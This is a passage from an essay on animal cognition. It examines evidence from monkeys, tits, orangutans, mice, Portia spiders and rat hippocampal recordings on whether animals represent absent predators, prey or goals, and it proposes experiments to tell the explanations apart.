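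Zuberbühler thinks the monkeys respond to whatever probably caused the birds' alarm. A defender of associative explanations could reply that the monkeys had learned a more specific link, that guinea fowl alarms after human voices are not followed by leopards. Zuberbühler concedes that a long enough chain of associations can always be constructed to explain the behaviour, particularly in wild animals whose past is unknown. Researchers usually favour such explanations when in doubt, following Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher faculty if a lower one would do.

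The original result also has a simple associative explanation. Male eagle alarms and eagle shrieks often occur close together, so the monkeys may have learned to expect one after the other. But this explanation still requires an inner state about something absent. For five minutes the monkey must retain something that concerns shrieks and not growls, or the two alarms would have the same effect. On this explanation, the state is about the sound an eagle makes rather than the eagle itself. Testing the monkeys with a silent stuffed eagle would help to settle which it is. If an eagle alarm also reduced their response to the sight of an eagle, a link between two sounds would not be enough to explain the effect.

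Diana monkeys seem to have learned at least some of what they know about alarm calls. Chimpanzees hunt these monkeys but also give alarm calls when they see a leopard (*Bioacoustic Field Research*), so a monkey that hears such a call should guard against the leopard too. Zuberbühler (2000) found that some Diana monkeys responded to these calls only by hiding in silence, as they do from chimpanzees. Their responses to leopard growls played five minutes later suggested that they had not understood the calls. In the bacterial cases, by contrast, a cell prepares for maltose the first time it meets lactose.

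### Tits that approach a stick

Japanese tits give a special alarm call when they find a snake. Rat snakes can enter nest cavities, and *Assessment of predation risk through referential communication in incubating birds* reports that females on eggs leave the nest box at once when they hear this call, then look at the ground. When they hear the general alarm call, which tits give for predators such as crows and martens, most stay inside and look out of the entrance. Both responses are useful, but either could be a fixed reaction to a sound, without any internal representation of the predator.

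In 2018 the biologist Toshitaka Suzuki tested whether the snake alarm makes tits look for a snake, using a method described in Suzuki's review *Animal linguistics*. Suzuki attracted a tit with recorded calls, then used a thin string to pull a wooden stick up a tree trunk or along the ground like a snake. Tits approached the stick during snake alarms but not during general alarms or recruitment calls, which birds use to attract one another when there is no predator. They ignored a stick that swung on a low shrub, even during snake alarms. Suzuki concludes that the alarm evokes a *search image*, a mental picture that helps the bird pick out a snake.

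The result could come from a chain of simple reactions in which the snake alarm makes a tit look down, it sees the stick, and the stick's movement draws it closer. Suzuki's use of both a trunk and the ground partly answers this objection. Tits that hear the general alarm move their heads from side to side, so they should easily notice a stick on a trunk, but they did not approach it there either.

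However, the snake alarm might just lower the tit's threshold for approaching anything that slithers. The tit would then be responding to the combination of a call and a movement, both of which it can perceive, without any mental image of a snake. The calls were still playing when the stick moved, so the experiment did not test whether an inner state persists without them. Suzuki could add a delay by stopping the calls five minutes before moving the stick. A coiled, motionless model snake would also help, because a search image should make it easier to find but a lower threshold for slithering would not.

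Suzuki later found the same pattern in coal tits, which listen to the alarms of Japanese tits. Kyoto University's *How do birds understand 'foreign' calls?* (2020) presents this as the first evidence that another species' alarm can set off a visual search. Suzuki thinks coal tits probably learn the connection by association. *Unlearned adaptive responses to heterospecific referential alarm calls in two bird species*, a study of Oriental tits and varied tits in Seoul, reports that these birds respond suitably to another species' alarms without having to learn to do so. Knowing whether a response is learned does not show whether the bird has a search image. A call could come to evoke an image through association, just as people learn by association what the word "snake" means.

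Arousal and representation can also occur together. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls, elicit affect-based and object-based mental representations in a bonobo* (2025) reports that alarm calls brought both an emotion and an object to mind in a single bonobo. An animal's fear at an alarm call is therefore not evidence that it has no idea what the call is about.

### Orangutans that wait before calling

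Unlike the tits, which had a cue throughout, the orangutans in *Time-space–displaced responses in the orangutan vocal system* (Lameira and Call, 2018) called after the cue had gone. An experimenter crawled along the floor of a Sumatran forest under a sheet that was tiger-striped, spotted, plain white or covered in an abstract pattern. This model predator stayed in view for two minutes after an orangutan had seen it, then left. Seven females took part in 24 trials and made no call in half of them. In the other 12, they gave alarm calls on average seven minutes after first seeing the model, and a female called while it was still in view in only one trial. The longest delay was 1,189 seconds from the first sighting, nearly 18 minutes after the model had left.

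Lameira and Call argue that the females were not just too frightened to call. Females started to climb soon after they saw the model, so fear had not paralysed them. Older females, who had presumably met more predators, did not call sooner. How long a female waited was unrelated to how long she then called, and females urinated and defecated about as often in trials with calls as without. Lameira and Call suggest that a mother keeps quiet to avoid attracting the predator, then calls to teach her infant that the predator was dangerous. They describe the teaching explanation as a working hypothesis.

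A mother who did this would have to retain some record of the encounter, but a delay can also arise from two fading states. Suppose the sight of the model produces an urge to call, with initial strength A, and an inhibition against calling, with initial strength B. They fade exponentially with time constants a and b, and b is shorter than a. If B is larger than A, calling begins when the inhibition has fallen to the level of the urge:

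B e^(−t/b) = A e^(−t/a)

t = ln(B/A) / (1/b − 1/a)

For illustration, assume that the urge to call decays with a time constant (a) of 30 minutes and the inhibition with a time constant (b) of 5 minutes. If the inhibition starts out twice as strong as the urge, the female calls after 4.2 minutes. If a closer predator makes it six times as strong, she calls after 10.8 minutes. Lameira and Call did find that females nearer to the model were less likely to call and took longer to do so (p = 0.037). Their arguments against paralysing fear do not rule out this explanation, because an animal can be free to climb and still be inhibited from calling. Neither the urge nor the inhibition contains any information about what the predator was or where it went.

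Lameira and Call give more weight to the effect of infant age. Mothers of younger infants were more likely to call and called sooner (p = 0.034), which Lameira and Call take as a sign that the mothers were judging the danger to someone else. But one of the seven females had no infant, and the analysis appears to have given her an infant age of zero, which is still the bottom of the range after the ages were rescaled. The youngest actual infant was five, so she may account for much of the effect. Even if the effect is real, a young infant might simply strengthen its mother's urge to call, which would shorten the delay in the equation above.

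Lameira and Call also consider a rival explanation that better supports the criterion. Forest cats hunt by ambush, so an orangutan may feel safer when it can see a tiger than when it knows one is hiding nearby. The late calls would then signal to the tiger that the orangutan had noticed it. This explanation doesn't require teaching, but it does require the orangutan to respond to a predator it can't see.

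An experimenter could test whether orangutans keep track of an unseen predator by showing them the predator model for two minutes, then having it either hide behind a nearby tree or walk far away. A fading state would produce similar delays in calling in both cases, at least if the two departures were equally alarming. An orangutan that kept track of the predator should call more, and watch the tree, when the model had hidden. The evidence so far comes from one set of encounters. *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* analyses alarm calls from the same seven females and the same models, so it is not a replication.

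### Mice that flee to a remembered shelter

The most detailed evidence about what an animal remembers comes from mice, although the absent target was a shelter. Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, let mice explore a circular platform 92 centimetres across with 20 identical holes, only one of which led to a shelter. They then projected a dark, expanding spot overhead, which frightens mice even if they have never seen one before. In 51 flights, 26 mice began to respond after about a fifth of a second and ran almost straight to the shelter, even when the spot was between them and it. They usually turned their heads towards the shelter before running.

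The researchers then frightened the mice with an ultrasonic sound and removed the possible cues one by one. When they turned the platform's outer ring and the landmarks attached to it, all eight mice ran to where the shelter had been. Mice ran just as accurately in complete darkness. When the researchers put a shelter in the middle of the platform and then took it away, frightened mice ran to the middle and stopped there, although mice normally avoid open spaces.

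Vale and colleagues suspect that the mice use *path integration*, which means keeping a running total of their own movements since they left the shelter. If v is the mouse's velocity, the vector that points back to the shelter is

h(t) = −∫ v dt

with the integral taken from the moment of departure. A mouse that runs 30 centimetres east and then 40 centimetres north should run back 30 centimetres west and 40 centimetres south, a straight line of 50 centimetres. The mouse needs continuous information about its own movement to keep h up to date, but no information from the shelter. The vector is therefore decoupled from its target. It is also much simpler than a map. Vale and colleagues can't rule out that the mice used some landmark beyond the platform as well.

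A learned habit is an unlikely explanation. Some mice had been in the shelter only once, for as little as 18 seconds, and still ran to it accurately the first time the threat appeared, before they could have practised the escape or learned that it worked. The expanding spot also doesn't always make mice flee. After the researchers closed the shelter and let the mice discover this, a slowly expanding spot made them freeze in 95% of trials and flee in 5%, but they fled when the shelter was open again.

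The mice could also correct their mistakes. Vale and colleagues moved the shelter to the opposite side and waited for each mouse to find it. At the next threat, four of the nine mice ran to the new place and five to the old one, but four of those five then ran straight on to the new shelter. After an average of four trials, all nine ran consistently to the new place. This comes close to the system-detectable error that Miłkowski requires of a representation, because the mouse arrives where the shelter should be, doesn't find it, and changes course. None of the other three experiments offers comparable evidence.

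Later studies support the view that escape depends on what a mouse has learned. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* found that mice with several routes to a shelter learn to prefer the shortest one as they explore, before they meet any threat. In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, mice saw 24 harmless expanding spots whose contrast gradually increased. Afterwards, they did not flee from a test spot in 171 of 177 trials. Ordinary habituation is enough to explain this result, but it does show that flight is not a fixed reflex.

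### Testing for a hidden predator

In all of Vale and colleagues' experiments, the mice could see or hear the threat. Researchers could use a similar platform to test whether mice keep track of a predator they can't see. It could have two shelters, X and Y, on opposite sides. A tunnel would start halfway between them and come out next to X, where a sliding door could close the exit. The mice would first explore the platform, shelters and tunnel without meeting a predator, with the door sometimes open and sometimes closed.

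On the day of the test, each mouse watches from a transparent box as a robot predator enters the tunnel. One group has seen that the exit is open, and another has seen the door close it. In a third group the exit is open, but the robot comes back out of the entrance and leaves the platform in full view. In the first two groups, the experimenter shuts the entrance behind the robot. Five minutes later the experimenter opens the box, projects an expanding spot overhead, and records which shelter the mouse chooses. The main explanations make different predictions:

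| Explanation | Exit open | Exit closed | Robot has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingering arousal | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Learned links from robot to tunnel and from tunnel to exit | Avoids X | Avoids X | Avoids X |
| Fear of open holes after a scare | Avoids X | No preference | Avoids X |
| A record of where the predator is | Avoids X | No preference | No preference |

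Mice should avoid X in the first group alone only if they have a record of where the robot is. They would have to combine what they saw the robot do with what they had learned about the tunnel and the door, although they had never seen a predator at the exit. Mice that had never met a predator would have had no opportunity to learn that the sight of the robot leaving signals safety. This alternative explanation is harder to rule out for wild monkeys, whose histories are unknown.

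Testing mice after longer waits would show how long the record lasts. If mice still avoided X the next day, they would hardly have seen the robot recently. Even then, the representation might not be detached in Gärdenfors's sense, because the platform could remind the mouse of the robot.

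## Jumping spiders taking detours to prey they cannot see

Researchers have already run a related experiment on spiders, in which the animal is the predator instead of the prey. It has to find its way to prey it saw some minutes earlier.

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders from Africa, Asia and Australia that prefer to eat other spiders. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes how a *Portia* enters another spider's web and plucks the silk, sometimes imitating a trapped insect, to lure the owner within reach. The owner may eat the *Portia* instead, so the direction of attack matters. *Extended spider cognition* describes a typical hunt for an orb weaver. The *Portia* watches its motionless prey from a distance, then takes a detour, often losing sight of the prey. It reappears near the top of the web, lowers itself on a line and grabs the orb weaver at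 the centre.

Jumping spiders have excellent eyesight but brains that would fit on a pinhead. Cross and colleagues note that even much larger spiders are estimated to have only tens of thousands of neurons, against about 85 billion in a human brain. A detour that hides the prey is therefore a strong test of whether such a small brain can form internal representations. A fielder or a robber fly can succeed by responding to a target in view, but a spider that just walks towards its prey may never reach it. If the spider succeeds by retaining something about the prey or the route, then retaining that information doesn't require a large brain.

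### Choosing between two routes

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, put female *Portia fimbriata* one at a time on a platform 25 centimetres high. From the top, the spider could see a lure, a dead spider hanging just above one of two dishes. A magnetic coil jiggled the lure until the spider turned towards it. A bent metal rod led from the floor to each dish. To reach the lure, the spider had to climb down, cross the floor to the pole where the correct rod began, and follow the rod to the dish. The rim of the dish hid the lure from the moment the spider left the platform until it climbed a second pole near the end.

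Tarsitano and Jackson used 12 versions of this apparatus. In some, the spider had to start by walking away from the lure, and in some it had to pass the wrong pole first. The researchers chose at random which dish would hold the lure, sprayed the lure to remove its smell, and wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests in case earlier spiders had left a trail. The spiders had grown up in the laboratory and had never faced a detour, and each was tested only once.

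The 12 versions formed six pairs, and the two versions in each pair differed only in which dish held the lure. In five pairs, the lure's position significantly affected which pole the spiders touched first, and most chose correctly. In one version of the sixth pair, very few spiders chose either pole, so the result for that pair was unclear.

These figures leave out the spiders that made no choice, most of which wandered around the base and walked off. The proportion that chose a pole varied between versions, but the accuracy of those that did choose did not detectably vary. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that a spider attempts a detour only when it can make out the route with enough confidence.

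A later experiment, published in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, ruled out the possibility that spiders glimpse the hidden prey on the way. A tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. From the top, the spider could see two boxes, one with lures and one with pieces of leaf, and a walkway leading to each. After the spider left the tower, the experimenters removed both the lures and the leaves. Cross and colleagues report that 251 spiders (94%) took the walkway to the box that had held the lures, and 15 took the other. In all 15 species tested, most spiders chose correctly, even though some had to walk past the wrong walkway first.

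### Deciding whether a detour is needed

Cross and Jackson, in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, gave *Portia africana* a different choice. A winding walkway always led to the display, and in half the trials with prey a straight causeway crossed the water as well. The display held either nine dead spiders or nine brown leaf pieces of about the same size. A low wall hid it once the spider left the tower. Spiders could also leave by an exit wall on the opposite side. They made these choices:

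| Display | Causeway | Front edge, towards the display | Walkway | Exit wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaf pieces | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaf pieces | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

No spider took the walkway after seeing leaves, so spiders did not use it just because it was there. With prey on display, most took the causeway if there was one and otherwise took the walkway. But 22 spiders went to the front edge when only water lay beyond it, as they would if they were simply heading for the prey.

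To limit the chance that spiders had changed their plans on the ground, Cross and Jackson counted only those that approached their chosen path directly. They suggest that a spider that has reached the start of the walkway simply follows it, but most did not follow it without turning back. Of the 38 spiders that chose the walkway when there was no causeway, 12 reached the display under the experiment's rules, compared with 41 of the 49 that chose the causeway. The evidence for a plan is therefore much stronger for the first move than for the rest of the journey.

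### Two readings of the spiders' behaviour

Schomaker (2004), in *Anticipation in cybernetic systems*, argues that all anticipation requires some form of representation to base predictions on, and uses jumping spiders as the main example. Schomaker mentions their detours only in passing and concentrates on the final leap at moving prey. The spider has to prepare the whole leap in advance and aim at a place the prey hasn't reached yet. Schomaker reasons that physical inertia can preserve traces of the past, but a system that predicts must set aside internal "slots" to compute and store estimates of the future.

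A leap may need less than this. Let x(t) be the prey's position now, x(t − δ) its position a short time δ ago, and T the duration of the leap. If the prey keeps moving at the same speed, the spider should aim at

aim = x(t) + (T/δ) [x(t) − x(t − δ)]

If a leap takes 0.1 seconds and the interval δ is 0.05 seconds, the equation becomes 3x(t) − 2x(t − δ), so if the prey was at 19 millimetres and is now at 20, the spider should aim at 22. A nervous system could produce this result by connecting two recent inputs to the muscles with fixed weights, without separately storing the prey's future position. One could call the aim itself an estimate of the future, but then Schomaker's argument shows only that the spider's output suits what comes next, which is true of all successful anticipation. Schomaker also holds that Watt's governor represents its surroundings while it runs, so on this view not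 every representation needs a separate store.

The detours would have been a better example for Schomaker, because they take minutes and the prey is out of sight for much of that time. But Facchin cites the same detours to argue that absent targets do not generally force an animal to rely on internal representations. Before a spider sets out, it stands on the platform and pivots, pointing its large front eyes at one object after another. Facchin describes this scanning as a "dance" that acquaints the spider with the path to its goal. Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied the scanning in *Portia labiata* in 1999 and found that spiders looked more at a complete route to the prey than at a route with a gap.

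Facchin claims that spiders can get the information they need from their surroundings, but does not claim that they have no representations. Schomaker and Facchin could therefore both be right. The open issue is how much of the information the spider gets by scanning and how much it has to retain.

### How scanning could find the route

A spider could choose the correct pole by following a simple rule while it stands on the platform:

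1. Look at the prey.
2. Move the gaze away from the prey along whatever solid object leads to it.
3. If the object ends in a gap, look back at the prey and try another direction.
4. When the gaze reaches the floor, walk to that spot.
5. Climb whatever is there and keep going.

In Tarsitano and Jackson's apparatus, the gaze would move from the lure to the rod above it, back along the rod and down the correct pole. The other rod leads to a dish with no lure, so the spider would never trace it. The rule works just as well when the correct pole is on the far side of the platform or beyond the wrong one. In a still simpler version, the spider would walk to the foot of whichever route it had looked at most. If its gaze turns back at every gap, the route it looks at most will usually be the complete one.

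The same rule fits the causeway experiment. The spider's gaze can follow a causeway straight from the prey to the front edge of the platform, but without a causeway the water leaves a gap and only the walkway is continuous. Leaf pieces don't start the process.

Tarsitano and Jackson found no link between how many spiders attempted a route and its type, such as clockwise or anticlockwise, or beginning towards the lure or away from it. They concluded that *Portia* does not use any simple decision rule. But a spider that followed the simple rule of tracing the route with its eyes would not need to treat these types differently, so the result counts only against other simple rules. As a next step, they suggested studying how the spiders scan the route.

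Cross and Jackson also reject simple rules, citing evidence of planning from several kinds of experiment. Cross and colleagues class *Portia* as a "Popperian creature", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for an animal that works out solutions before acting on them. The robot Murphy does this offline, but a spider on the tower may only be trying out routes by looking along the real apparatus. That would be planning in a useful sense, since the spider avoids walking down dead ends, but it would be searching online.

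*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* uses *Portia* to argue that researchers should not automatically start from the simplest explanation. Because these spiders are already known to hunt many kinds of prey in varied ways, there is reason to expect complex abilities. That is a fair point about where to start, but it doesn't help researchers decide whether the spiders trace a route by eye or plan it on an internal map, since either would make their hunting flexible.

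### What the spider has to retain

Scanning cannot be the whole explanation, because the spider stops scanning and climbs down. On the floor it can no longer see the prey, which in the 2016 experiment is gone by then. Both walkways are still there, but nothing about them now indicates which one led to food, so the spider must have kept something from its time on the tower.

The spider could choose correctly by retaining only a heading or a tendency to approach one pole. Climbing down the side of the tower that faces the correct pole and going to the first pole it meets would require even less memory, but spiders also chose correctly in set-ups where the wrong pole came first. The spider therefore retains at least a direction or a destination, which guides its behaviour after the prey has disappeared. However, this retained state could represent the pole, which is still present, rather than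 the prey.

Tarsitano and Jackson's data on when spiders gave up suggest that the spiders retained more than the rule "climb and keep going". Spiders on the wrong route abandoned it more often than spiders on the correct one, even on stretches where neither group could see the lure (p < 0.001), and the rule does not predict this difference. Almost half of those that chose the wrong route gave up at the top of the first pole. A spider that remembered where the prey was could see from there that the rod led elsewhere, and so detect its own error, as Miłkowski requires of a representation.

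But the spiders on the two routes may have differed from the start. Some of those on the wrong pole may have been wandering without ever having worked out a route, which would have made them more likely to give up anyway. An experimenter could settle this by letting spiders view the lure and then placing each one on top of a randomly chosen pole. If those on the wrong pole still gave up more often, the reason could not be that different spiders choose different poles.

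### When different prey is waiting

Experiments in which the prey changed while out of sight provide better evidence that spiders retain information about the prey itself. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes the design Cross and Jackson used in 2014, which did not involve a detour. A *Portia africana* faced a lure within leaping distance for 30 seconds, and then an opaque shutter hid the lure for 90 seconds. When the shutter rose, the spider saw either the same lure or a different one.

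Fewer spiders attacked when the lure had been swapped for one of another species, or for a differently coloured form of the same species. Turning the same kind of lure to face another way had no detectable effect. According to Cross and colleagues, the order in which the two kinds of prey appeared did not matter, so the spiders weren't just refusing less attractive prey. Lingering hunger or excitement cannot explain the result either, because the spiders would have been equally hungry or excited whichever lure they saw next.

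In a 2017 experiment, a spider viewed prey lures from one tower, then took a detour across a walkway and up a second tower with opaque walls. During the climb, the experimenters either replaced the scene or put the original one back. At the top, the spider could cross a ramp to the lures or turn away. Fewer spiders crossed when one lure had become two, three or four, or when two had become three, four or six, than when the original scene was put back. The reverse changes had the same effect. Changes between three and four lures, or between three and six, made no detectable difference, and neither did changes in the lures' size or arrangement when their number stayed the same.

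Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* distinguishes one, two and "many", and holds a representation of the number for up to 21 minutes, the longest interval between the views from the two towers. The spider may have relied on memory for less time than that, since the scene seems to have stayed in view until the spider began to climb the second tower.

No scanning rule for finding a route explains these results, because the spider has to retain something specific to the kind or number of prey, and that state has to affect how it responds to what it sees next. Cross and colleagues call this expectancy violation, meaning the scene does not match what the spider expected. A more cautious interpretation is that a *Portia* hesitates in front of anything that differs from what it saw last. That would still require a memory of the absent prey, but not a prediction about where the prey will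 be.

Researchers could distinguish the two by showing a spider one kind of prey at the end of the left walkway and another at the end of the right, then swapping the prey after the spider had set out towards one of them. Both kinds would be equally familiar, so a spider that hesitated on finding the wrong kind would need a record of which prey was at which place. That record could also guide the spider to the prey.

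### How cheap an offline state can be

A spider could produce most of these results by remembering a few bits of information for a minute or more. Choosing between two walkways takes one bit, and distinguishing between one, two and many takes about 1.6 bits. A *Portia* may well remember much more, such as the layout of the whole route, but it does not need to, because the walkway will still be there when it arrives.

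This makes it unlikely that only large-brained animals can hold information about absent things. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* goes further and traces the ability to a common ancestor of all these animals. Running a model offline to compare possible actions, as Murphy does, may be far more demanding than holding such information, but a *Portia* that has compared the routes by eye before leaving the tower doesn't need to do it.

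## Rats looking ahead at a choice point

Researchers can directly record brain activity that likely carries a rat's representations while the rat decides which way to go, whereas they can only infer what a *Portia* spider retains by watching where it walks. They record mainly from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that both rats and people need for remembering places and events.

### Reading a place from the brain

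Many neurons in the hippocampus are *place cells*. Each fires mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings, the cell's place field. Anyone who records enough of these cells at once can work out where the rat is without looking at it. Let fᵢ(x) be the average firing rate of cell i when the rat is at place x, and nᵢ the number of times the cell fires in a short period τ. If all places are equally likely beforehand and the cells fire independently, the probability that the activity stands for x is proportional to

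∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ e^(−τ fᵢ(x))

where the product runs over all the cells. Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second in the left arm of a maze and twice a second in the right arm, while cell B does the reverse. In a tenth of a second, A fires twice and B not at all. The exponential terms come to the same for both arms, so the left arm is (20/2)² = 100 times as likely as the right.

While a rat runs, the decoded location is usually close to the rat's actual location. But sometimes the cells for one place fire while the rat is somewhere else, which researchers call *remote* activity. Remote activity isn't always offline, because the rat may be able to see the place whose cells are firing. Decoding also produces a location for any firing pattern, even random noise, so researchers compare their results with shuffled data.

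Remote activity takes two forms. When a rat moves or looks around, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a rhythm called *theta*. Within a theta cycle, place cells often fire in a sequence called a *theta sweep*, first for the place the rat has just passed, then for where it is, then for what lies ahead. When the rat stops to eat or rest, the hippocampus produces *sharp-wave ripples*, bursts lasting one or two tenths of a second in which place cells can run through a whole route. Researchers call this *replay*, even when the route is a shortcut the rat has never taken.

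### Sweeps at a fork

In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded place cells in rats at a decision point in a T-shaped maze. The location decoded from the cells' activity moved forward down one path and then down the other. It ran ahead of the rat more than behind it, so the cells were not just retracing the rat's route. The same happened when a rat was recovering from a wrong turn. The rats seemed to be considering where each path led.

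Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that rats don't have to stop to look ahead. Their rats ran towards a fork where they had to choose left or right without a cue. The cells representing the two arms often took turns firing on successive theta cycles, each for about an eighth of a second. In 141 stretches, the activity switched sides over at least four cycles in a row. The alternation was unlikely to be chance (p < 0.05) in 93 of these stretches, compared with about seven expected by chance alone. Alternation was common when the rats were running fast and not turning their heads to look.

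A rat can enter only one arm at a time, so much of this activity corresponds to a path the rat is not about to take. If the activity stands for anything, it stands for an option rather than what the rat expects to do. This fits the team's finding that the activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would choose.

### Paths to a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, found a much closer link between replay and what rats did next. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. On every other trial the chocolate was in a "home" well, which changed each day. On the trials between, it was in a well the rat could not predict. Rats reached the home well faster and by shorter paths than the unpredictable wells, so they remembered where it was and were not just detecting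 chocolate.

The team recorded between 103 and 250 neurons at once and found 2,028 replays of paths across the arena. The replays lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. When a rat was away from home, its replays ended at the home well much more often than at any other. They put less emphasis on places where the rat had spent even longer, so time spent at the home well doesn't explain the difference. They also put little emphasis on the well where the rat had last found chocolate at an unpredictable location, which was never the right place to go next.

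Replays that occurred away from home also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. If the rat then went somewhere other than home, the replay tended to match that path instead. For the first 19 trials of each day, every trip home began at a new well, so the rat could not have been repeating a route it had learned that day. The wells were in the same open arena as the rat, but nothing it could see marked one of them as home, so it had to remember which one was.

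Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, found that the cells active in the last five seconds before a rat entered a search arena predicted both its destination and its path.

### Replay of the past

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) state their conclusion in their title, *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*. They trained four rats on a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward. After 4 to 15 rewards, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search again. Before each choice, the rat had to keep its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which left plenty of time for replay.

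Replay of an arm didn't change how likely rats were to visit it. If they were using replay to plan, it should have made a visit more likely, or perhaps less likely if they had considered the arm and rejected it. Rats mostly replayed arms that had given reliable rewards, even after the rewards had stopped, and arms they hadn't visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues infer that replay helps to preserve memories that might otherwise fade.

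Other results are mixed. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which rats chose between two paths. Once the rats were choosing correctly more than 85% of the time, replay just before the choice favoured the correct path. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, where one arm gave electric shocks, very few replays happened at the choice point. Two of them traced a path up a shock arm in a rat that then chose the safe one. This could have been a warning, but two replays are too few to tell.

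Replay may serve both planning and memory preservation, at different times. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they replayed paths they had taken less often recently. This might explain why the rat experiments disagree. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to find a new way across open ground, whereas Gillespie's knew all eight arms of the maze well and only had to remember which one to visit.

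Gillespie's result counts more against anticipation than against representation. An old goal on the other side of the maze is as absent as a future one. If her team is right, a rat that replays the old goal has an inner state about something it can't perceive, but that state isn't preparing the rat for what happens next.

### Sweeps as a search

Theta sweeps at a fork could also be a routine scan of the surroundings that happens to run up both arms, rather than deliberation. *Left-right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal-hippocampal maps of space* (Vollan, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from place cells and *grid cells*, neurons in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that help to map the rat's position. As a rat moved about, the sweeps went about 30 degrees to one side of its heading on one theta cycle and 30 degrees to the other side on the next, even when it had no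 choice between two paths.

In August 2026, Mesa, in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, described three studies which suggest that rats scan from side to side by default but aim their sweeps when they have a goal or are attending to something. *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation* reports that aimed sweeps appeared as rats learned where to find a reward and predicted the path a rat was about to take.

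*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction* used a maze of small hexagonal platforms, which the experimenters could raise to stop a rat from heading straight for its goal. Even then, the sweeps pointed towards the goal. They would have repeatedly been wrong as predictions of the rat's next step, so they more likely indicate where the goal is. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* found that the average firing of place cells before a choice differed between two routes to the same goal. An experimenter could therefore tell which route a rat would take, but the firing pattern did not represent the goal itself. The hippocampus may hold both kinds of information, in different aspects of its activity.

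In the third study, *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, by Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues (2026), rats chased a piece of food on a string. Their sweeps narrowed and followed the food. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight* (2026), the sweeps could follow it round behind a rat that was sitting still, so they weren't just preparation for a movement. But the food was close by and the rat may have seen or smelled it, which would make this online use. The study also found sweeps in REM sleep, when rats presumably get no input from the places concerned. Those sweeps are clearly detached from their targets, but they don't guide any behaviour at the time. The remembered goals in the other two studies are better candidates for offline use, because the target is absent and the rat is acting.

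### Rats that turn on a remote place for a reward

Two teams have trained rats to activate place cells for locations away from their own. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, put rats on a spherical treadmill inside a virtual arena. Each rat first ran to a series of goals, each marked by a tall cue, while a computer learned to decode the rat's position from its place cells. Then the team disconnected the treadmill from the virtual arena. Ten times a second, the computer decoded a place from the rat's hippocampal activity and moved the rat's virtual position towards it. To get to a goal, the rat had to activate the cells for places it had not yet reached.

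Three of the four rats succeeded, taking 15.1 seconds on average to reach a goal, compared with 6.9 seconds when running. Part of the difference was a delay in the decoding. Simulated trials that paired the same paths with randomly chosen goals took much longer, so the rats' paths were directed at the goals rather than random. The rats also reached the goal in ten trials in which they did not move at all. In a second task, a rat stayed at the centre of the arena and used its place cells to move an object to the goal and hold it there. One rat once kept this up for 44 seconds without moving the treadmill.

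This shows impressive control, but the goal cue was visible throughout. A rat could look at the cue and let the sight of it activate the right cells. The rats usually turned to face the goal, as one would expect if they did this.

Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, removed the cue. Six rats explored a maze with two arms and then stayed at a port in the centre, from which they couldn't see the end of either arm. When a rat's place cells represented the end of the target arm, a tone sounded, and the rat could collect a reward by poking its nose into the port. The team switched the target arm every three days.

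All six rats learned to earn the maximum number of rewards in at least some sessions. They represented the required place about twice as often as in earlier sessions, when the team rewarded them for turning their heads. Activity representing the near end of the arm, which the rats could partly see, did not increase. In 65% to 75% of the rewarded cases, the activity either represented only the far end or jumped there from the rat's position. It ran along the whole arm in only 1% to 4% of them. Seeing the arm is therefore unlikely to have triggered the activity.

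A rat could learn to produce the pattern more often without trying to think of a place. The pattern occurs now and then anyway, the tone follows, and the pattern becomes more frequent, just as a rat presses a lever more often if the lever delivers food. Even so, the rat can produce the pattern without current input from its target, as the criterion requires.

Neither experiment can establish that the rat's own brain uses the pattern to represent that place. In both, the consumer of the pattern is a computer. Lai's rats reached the goal because the computer moved them there, and Coulter's rats poked their noses into the port because they heard a tone. To find a consumer in the rat's brain, researchers have to interfere with the activity and see whether the rat's behaviour changes.

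### Interfering with the activity

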